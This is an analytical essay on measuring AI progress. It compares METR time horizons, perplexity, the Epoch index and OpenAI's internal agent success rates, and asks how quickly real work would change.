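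METR's existing tasks make that comparison difficult because the longer ones also tend to be harder. The 2025 blog post *anthropic is going all in on ability without intelligence* notes that the short tasks tend to be easy, such as a web search, while the long ones need much more specialised knowledge.

### A join in the ruler

Lewis also doubts the apparent acceleration in 2024. A smooth change of scale can bend a whole curve but can't create a sharp break at one date, so his explanation requires a break in the scale itself. He suggests that the way METR joined its tests may have caused one.

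About a quarter of METR's tasks are very short, single actions. Most of the others are longer jobs with many steps, which separate strong models from weak ones more sharply. For example, an AI that improves from 98% to 99% on single steps raises its success rate on 50-step jobs from 36% to 61%. An AI improving at a constant rate would therefore seem to speed up as it moved from the short tasks to the long ones. Scores on METR's tasks do start to rise faster at about 25%, where the short tasks run out.

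One result shows that a single success curve fits short and long tasks badly. When Lewis changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every short task it had failed, its estimated horizon fell by about 25%, though a measure of ability shouldn't fall when the AI does better. The extra successes made the fitted curve steeper, so it dropped to 50% success at a shorter task length.

Epoch's index may have a similar join. Benchmarks released since the start of 2024 are on average about 1.5 times as sharp as older ones, and many test mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which suit reasoning models. If so, the agreement between the index and the time horizons is weaker evidence of a real acceleration than it seems, because they may share the same flaw. Lewis concedes that his evidence is far from conclusive. Even with sharper benchmarks, the index could be correctly measuring a real acceleration.

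The companies' separate records count against the simplest version of his explanation. If the join alone caused the break, each company's models should have started improving faster once they were scored on the harder tests. But nostalgebraist noted that Anthropic's models started improving faster only in late 2025, well after they were first scored on those tests. The records fit better with the idea that new benchmarks favoured reasoning models, since OpenAI released the first reasoning model.

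The best test would be to run old and new models on one large set of tasks of equal sharpness, covering the whole range of difficulty. If the 2024 break disappeared, that would show the tests had caused it. Dropping the older benchmarks would reveal little, because early models score close to zero on the newer ones and the remaining data would be too noisy to show a break. Even if Lewis is right, the join affects only the comparison between the periods before and after 2024, not the growth since, which lies far beyond the range of the short tasks.

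### Prediction error as a yardstick

A language model's prediction error does have a true zero. During the first stage of training, called pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. If it gives the tokens that actually follow the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N, then

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

perplexity = e^loss

A perplexity of 4 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Even here, the size of an improvement depends on whether one measures it in perplexity or loss. When perplexity falls by a factor of four, from 16 to 4, the loss only halves.

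OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a common measure for AI companies and published OpenAI's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Cotra and Denain calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast.

This trend has a different shape from the others. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while time horizons grew enormously. Judged by loss alone, OpenAI made little progress for almost three years and then progressed rapidly. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that neither Epoch's index nor METR's new index shows a break in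 early 2026. METR tentatively explains the gap by suggesting that models also differ in how well they use extra output, such as longer reasoning, which loss doesn't measure.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), argued on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss is useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. Kaplan added that loss doesn't depend on the later reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. The Chinese blogger 极客慢生活 (2026), in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, gives figures from Anthropic's version of the index. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all had losses between 0.902 and 0.904, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on the index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. Loss doesn't rank these models in the same order as the index, so it can't serve as a scale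 of overall capability, however exact its zero is.

### Hours and money

One reply to Lewis is that time has economic value, whatever true capability may be. Employers pay for work by the hour, so a machine that can take over a 40-hour job instead of a 20-hour one has become more useful, regardless of psychology. Lewis partly accepts this. He also concedes that our impressions may be misleading, since people perceive light and sound roughly logarithmically and may perceive ability the same way.

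The reply works best for tasks that most trained people can finish. It fails for a task like discovering general relativity in 1915, which an average physicist might never have managed in any number of hours. Longer horizons also don't translate directly into hours saved. Lewis notes that while horizons rose from about one hour to five, the effect of AI on programmers in METR's studies went from a slowdown of about 20% to a speedup of about 20%, though the speedup finding came with many caveats.

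Money is also a ratio scale, and Lewis considers economic measures the least bad option because people already care about them and don't need to be told why a doubling of unemployment matters. But revenue depends on prices as well as on what AI can do. If the price of a given task falls tenfold in a year and customers buy ten times as many tasks, revenue stays flat while AI does ten times as much work. Economic figures also arrive late, so they give little warning.

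### Crossing dates survive a change of scale

Some forecasts don't need a true scale of capability. Let x(t) be any measure that rises over time, L the threshold, and f any function that keeps the order of its inputs. Then

x(t) ≥ L exactly when f(x(t)) ≥ f(L)

so the measure crosses the threshold on the same date whichever scale one uses.

This example uses GPT-6 Astra's horizon of about 40 hours and a threshold of one working month, or 167 hours. The table uses a doubling time of 3.6 months and a rough conversion of 4.5 index points per doubling.

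| Scale | Start | Threshold | Rate of growth | Time to threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | 40 | 167 | doubles every 3.6 months | 7.4 months |
| Doublings above one hour | 5.3 | 7.4 | 0.28 a month | 7.4 months |
| Index points above Astra | 0 | 9.3 | 1.25 a month | 7.4 months |

Astra came out in September 2026, so all three rows put the crossing in spring 2027 if the trend holds. The time between two named thresholds also stays the same whichever scale is used. Going from day-long to month-long tasks takes 4.4 doublings, or about 16 months, whether a chart shows the growth as a steep curve or a straight line.

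The date predicted by the sudden-arrival argument therefore still holds, because the argument only needs a measure with a regular trend and a threshold marked on it, and that measure doesn't have to be capability itself. The claim that observers will be surprised is less secure, because it assumes that they extend recent change in a straight line, and a straight line on one scale is a curve on another. Someone who extends Astra's horizon in a straight line in hours expects it to reach the month-long threshold after more than 16 months, while someone who does the same in index points gets the right answer, 7.4 months. If people experience AI progress in something closer to index points, as Lewis thinks, compounding won't mislead them much.

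People following a trend could still be surprised if they don't know where the threshold is. Lewis objects that forecasters often extend a trend to a round number without establishing whether anything important happens there. An AI that can replace a researcher poses the reverse problem, because it would plainly matter but nobody knows where it would fall on any of these scales. Yudkowsky made this complaint when OpenAI published its chart, saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity.

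## Does fast doubling make change in actual work sudden?

If AI's time horizon doubles quickly, actual work will change suddenly only if AI's success rate falls steeply as tasks get longer. In that case, each doubling turns many failures into successes, and AI can go from being unable to do a kind of work to doing it routinely in about two years. If the success rate falls only slightly with task length, the horizon can double just as fast while success on any given task rises slowly for a decade. The success rate falls steeply with length on METR's software tasks, but a much larger study of ordinary work tasks found only a slight decline.

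### From 10% success to 90%

On METR's success curve, the log-odds of success, ln(p/(1 − p)), fall by a fixed amount, here called b, each time the task length doubles. If the AI's horizon doubles and the curve keeps its shape, the log-odds on every task rise by b. Going from 10% to 90% takes a rise of 2 · ln 9 ≈ 4.39, so

doublings needed = 4.39 / b

time needed = 4.39 · T / b

where T is the doubling time.

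Two points on the curve are enough to calculate b. At 80% success the log-odds are ln 4 ≈ 1.39, so if the 50% horizon is R times as long as the 80% horizon, b = 1.39 / log₂ R. In METR's results, as tdo lists them, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 92 minutes at 50% and 20 minutes at 80%. That makes R 4.6 and b 0.63, so the horizon has to double seven times for the success rate on a task to rise from 10% to 90%. GPT-5's horizons of 137 and 25 minutes give just under eight doublings. Seven doublings take about two years at the recent pace of 3.6 months each, or four years at the older pace of seven months.

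The curve may be getting flatter. METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 were 14.5 hours at 50% and 63 minutes at 80%, which would mean 12 doublings, or three and a half years at the recent pace. Commenters on *METR Time Horizons* noticed that the 50% and 80% horizons had diverged after years of moving together. One suggested that noise had inflated the recent 50% figures, which is plausible because METR had few tasks long enough to test the model and later lowered its 50% estimate to about 12 hours.

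### Sixty thousand ratings by workers

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) tested AI on a far wider range of work. The researchers, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), started from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation. They used GPT-4 to pick out the 63% of tasks where a language model might save at least a tenth of the time, and GPT-5 to write short, realistic examples of those tasks. They then collected answers from 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025.

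People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated each answer from 1 to 9, without being told that an AI had written it. A 7 or higher meant that a manager would accept the answer without edits, and a 9 meant that it was better than an average worker's. The results cover more than 6,000 tasks and 60,000 ratings. Across all the models, 60% of answers scored at least 7, and 27% scored 9.

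On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from roughly 60% in mid-2024 to 70% in late 2025. Their time horizon doubled every 2.7 months, faster than the one METR measured. But the log-odds of success fell by only 0.27 for each tenfold increase in task length, or 0.27 × log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.081 per doubling. At that slope, raising the success rate from 10% to 90%, a log-odds increase of 4.39, takes 4.39 / 0.081 ≈ 54 doublings of the time horizon, or about 12 years at 2.7 months each.

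The table follows a task on which AI starts with a 10% success rate. The METR column uses o3's curve and a doubling time of 3.6 months.

| Years later | Success with METR's curve | Success with the MIT curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 48% | 14% |
| 2 | 88% | 19% |
| 4 | over 99% | 32% |
| 8 | over 99% | 67% |
| 12 | over 99% | 89% |

A doubling time therefore gives little idea of how fast work is changing unless one also knows the slope. Mertens and colleagues point out that if the curve were almost flat, a tiny improvement would make the doubling time extremely short but automate almost nothing. They prefer to measure progress by the success rate on tasks of a fixed length, which rose by 8 to 10 percentage points a year.

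That is still rapid progress. AI had already reached about 70% on 90-minute tasks, so at the same pace it would reach 90% in less than four more years. Mertens and colleagues project that AI will complete most of these text-based tasks acceptably 88–97% of the time by 2030. They treat this as an upper bound because growth in computing power may slow.

A flat curve also spreads the change across more kinds of work. An AI that succeeds at 90% of one-hour tasks would succeed at 85% of 40-hour tasks with the MIT slope, but only 24% with o3's slope. With the steeper curve, AI takes over short tasks first, which gives people who do long tasks several years' warning. With the flatter curve, AI improves slowly at short and long tasks at the same time, so workers can't protect themselves by moving to longer text-based tasks.

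### A half-life for AI agents

Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for a steep success curve in 2025. Suppose an AI has the same chance of making a fatal mistake during each minute of a task, measured in human working time. Its chance of finishing then decays like a radioactive sample:

p(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Here t is the length of the task and h is the AI's 50% horizon, which acts as a half-life. An AI with a two-hour horizon would succeed at 71% of one-hour tasks, 25% of four-hour tasks and 6% of eight-hour tasks.

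| Task length, compared with the 50% horizon | Half-life model | METR's curve for o3 | MIT curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-eighth | 92% | 87% | 56% |
| Half | 71% | 65% | 52% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice | 25% | 35% | 48% |
| Eight times | 0.4% | 13% | 44% |
| Doublings to go from 10% to 90% | 4.4 | 7 | 54 |

In Ord's model, a task would go from 10% to 90% success in 16 months at the recent pace. METR's curve is flatter than the model's. The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon in Ord's model, but Kwa and colleagues found it was between a sixth and a quarter. Differences between tasks could explain this. If some eight-hour tasks carry a low risk of a fatal mistake and others a high risk, the AI will complete more of them than a single failure rate implies.

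Mertens and colleagues extend the idea by separating a task's length from its number of steps. In their model, success requires a chain of N dependent steps to go right, and N grows with the task's length t as

N = N₀ · t^γ

where N₀ and γ are constants. The larger γ is, the steeper the success curve. They reanalysed METR's data and found a slope of 1.08 per tenfold increase in length, four times their own. If METR's tasks need ten times as many dependent steps when they are ten times as long, the MIT tasks would need only 10^(1/4) ≈ 1.8 times as many. This fits the way people judge the two kinds of work. One wrong line can make a program fail its test, but a manager may accept a report with a weak paragraph.

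(The slope of 1.08 is about half of what o3's horizons imply, and would mean 13.5 doublings, or four years. The likely reason is that it comes from combining models with very different horizons, which blurs the drop in success.)

### Is the MIT curve too flat?

The type of job doesn't explain the difference between the two studies. For computing and mathematical occupations, the closest to METR's tasks, the MIT slope was 0.29, hardly steeper than the average. Personal care and service had the steepest slope of the 22 job families, at 0.39, and about half of the families showed no detectable decline with task length. Mertens and colleagues also checked whether METR's very short tasks explained the difference, but removing them lowered METR's slope only from 1.08 to 0.99.

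The format of the tasks is a more likely cause. Each example was about 150 words long and contained everything the AI needed, and answers were limited to 700 words. Yet a tenth of the examples supposedly took a person 25 hours or more. A person may spend much of that time finding information, consulting colleagues or working with files, which the AI didn't have to do, so a 25-hour task could be about as hard for the AI as a one-hour task.

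*New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026), MIT FutureTech's own summary, notes that AI still fails at more than 95% of remote freelance projects. A success rate below 5% is far lower than 60%, which suggests that doing a whole project is much harder than answering a self-contained question about it.

Careless or inconsistent ratings would also flatten the curve, because random answers pull success towards the same level at every task length. For the best models, success fell from 67% on tasks of about six minutes to 44% on tasks of five days. With a slope of 1.08, it would have fallen from about 84% to 16%. About two-thirds of the ratings would have to be unrelated to quality to reduce that 68-point drop to the observed 23 points, so noise is probably only part of the explanation. Mistakes in the reported task lengths also flatten the curve, but Mertens and colleagues calculated that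 the typical error would have to be a factor of 5.5 to explain the difference.

METR's slope is also uncertain. *How to game the METR plot* notes that METR's original data had only 14 tasks between one and four hours, the range that mattered most for the models of 2025. The topics of those tasks were public, so a company could train its models on similar problems, even by accident. Mertens and colleagues note that METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) covers other kinds of tasks but does not report slopes for them.

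A slowly rising average can also hide sudden changes in individual tasks. Suppose AI's success rate on each task rises from 10% to 90% within a year, but the rise starts at different times over a decade for different tasks of the same length. Average success would rise slowly, but anyone who did only one of those tasks would see an abrupt change. METR's results for GPT-5 partly fit this pattern, because the model always succeeded at some tasks near its horizon and always failed at others. The MIT study therefore gives better evidence about jobs that combine many tasks than about specialists who depend on one.

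### Abilities that seem to appear all at once

Researchers had already argued over sudden gains when comparing models of different sizes. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), by Jason Wei and colleagues, listed dozens of tasks on which small language models did no better than chance and larger ones did much better. For example, versions of GPT-3 could hardly add three-digit numbers unless they had at least 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Wei and colleagues argued that nobody could have predicted this ability by extrapolating from the smaller versions.

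Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues at Stanford replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring often creates the jump. If a model must get every token of a ten-token answer right, raising its accuracy per token from 70% to 90% and then to 99% raises its success rate from 3% to 35% and then to 90%. When the researchers gave partial credit, many of the jumps turned into smooth curves. In BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the apparent jumps occurred under two scoring rules that gave no credit for a nearly correct answer.

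This undermines the claim that the jumps are unpredictable, but users may still experience them as sudden. An accountant can't use a total with one wrong digit, so all-or-nothing scoring is the right measure of whether AI can do that job. Someone who only checked totals would be surprised by a change they could have seen coming by tracking the accuracy of each token. For a first draft that a person will edit anyway, partial credit is a better measure, and progress would feel more gradual.

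Later work found that scoring explains some jumps but not all. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported that models stayed near chance on several tasks until their pretraining loss (their error in predicting text) fell below a certain level, even when the scoring gave partial credit. The same year, Charlie Snell and colleagues found that small models given extra training on a task began to improve at it earlier. They used this to predict when models without the extra training would improve, up to about four times the compute of the models they had tested. Someone who looks for warning signs can therefore find them before at least some real jumps.

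A jump on these charts is also slower than it looks, because the horizontal axis usually shows training compute on a log scale. If an ability appears over a tenfold increase in compute, and the compute used for leading language models grows fivefold a year, the jump takes about 17 months. Users can still see the whole jump in one day if no company releases a model during those months.

### How agents perform inside OpenAI

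AI companies' records of their own work provide a check on both studies because they cover real tasks, not ones designed as tests. For *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether coding agents had succeeded at tasks its researchers gave them. Success generally rose between January and July across several task lengths. But people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

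OpenAI published a sequel with the same main title in November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives OpenAI's estimates of how often agents finished without human help.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The second row covers tasks twice as long as the first, so the slope is the difference in log-odds between the rows. It was 0.69 per doubling in March and 0.46 in October, close to o3's 0.63 on METR's tasks and far steeper than the MIT result. Log-odds rose by 1.05 in seven months for the shorter tasks and by 1.28 for the longer ones. At those rates, the success rate for either length would take 24 to 29 months to rise from 10% to 90%. This is good evidence that real work can change about as suddenly as METR's curve implies, at least in AI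 research.

However, OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so the rise does not measure capability alone. Success also varied widely by type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without help at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks writing code to run and serve models. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that "humans are still central to AI development".

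### Naam's comparison with the benchmarks

Naam used the companies' data to argue that benchmark horizons greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. He estimated 80% horizons from the benchmark scores of the models OpenAI and Google used. These were 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as the one in Google's. When he instead used the best model available on 1 September, which had an estimated benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours, the ratios rose to 133 and 177. These ratios imply internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

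Naam responds to three objections to his comparison: the benchmark index he used may not be the ideal measure, Anthropic may be far ahead, and some tasks in the companies' data may be impossible.

The first objection has some force because Naam converted scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into time horizons instead of using horizons measured by METR. But METR's measurements also show a large gap. GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon is about 40 hours. If its 80% horizon is 5 to 14 times shorter, as the ratios for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 suggest, it is about three to eight hours, which is still 14 to 40 times OpenAI's internal figure.

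A large lead for Anthropic could help explain the gaps of 133 and 177, since those compare OpenAI and Google with the best model from any company. It can't explain the gaps of 33 and 41, which compare models from the same company with one another.

Impossible tasks are a more serious problem for Naam's argument, because he uses an 80% success threshold. Researchers sometimes ask for things that can't be done, such as making a flawed idea work. If a share u of all tasks is impossible, an AI must succeed at 0.8/(1 − u) of the remaining tasks to reach 80% overall. The table shows how much this shortens the 80% horizon on a curve with b = 0.6, roughly the slope in METR's data.

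| Share of tasks that are impossible | Success needed on the others | 80% horizon becomes shorter by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 1 |
| 10% | 89% | 2.2 |
| 15% | 94% | 5 |
| 19% | 99% | 32 |
| 20% | 100% | no limit |

If 19% of tasks were impossible, that alone would produce nearly all of the 33-fold gap. An 80% horizon is therefore a poor measure when nobody has checked that the tasks can be done.

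Impossible tasks affect the 50% horizon less. Even if 19% of tasks were impossible, they would shorten it by a factor of only 1.7. A curve drawn through OpenAI's two success rates for October puts its internal 50% horizon at about 2.2 hours, one-eighteenth of Astra's 40 hours on METR's tasks. Allowing for that many impossible tasks would still leave a tenfold gap. Naam is therefore right that benchmark horizons greatly overstate how long agents can work alone on real research, though the gap is probably smaller than his figures suggest.

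### A delay or a growing gap?

A constant gap would only delay when AI reaches each level of real work. A 33-fold gap is five doublings, so the delay would be about a year and a half at the recent pace. Naam argues, however, that the gap is growing. He finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than it would have on METR's trend.

OpenAI's published success rates support him, but they cover only two task lengths at two dates. The table gives the horizons these rates imply, assuming success follows the type of curve METR uses. The 80% figures are especially rough because they require extending the curve to tasks much shorter than those in the data.

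| | March | October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6 times |
| Internal 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |
| METR's trend over seven months | | | 3.8 times |

On these figures, the gap grew by about half at 50% success and tripled at 80%. Either agents' reliability is improving more slowly than their ability to do longer tasks, or impossible tasks are holding down the 80% horizon while the agents improve. In the second case, part of the growth in the 80% gap would be an illusion. A shift towards harder assignments would have a similar effect, because OpenAI sorts tasks by length, not difficulty.

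The slower growth at 50% is a doubling every five months. If it continued, OpenAI's agents would have an even chance of completing a month-long research task without help in spring 2029, about two years after METR's trend reaches that level on benchmark tasks. The delay would be longer for each later threshold. But five months is still shorter than the seven-month doubling time that METR first reported, and success on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months. So a growing gap can delay the date when AI works alone on long projects, while shorter work still changes within a couple of years.
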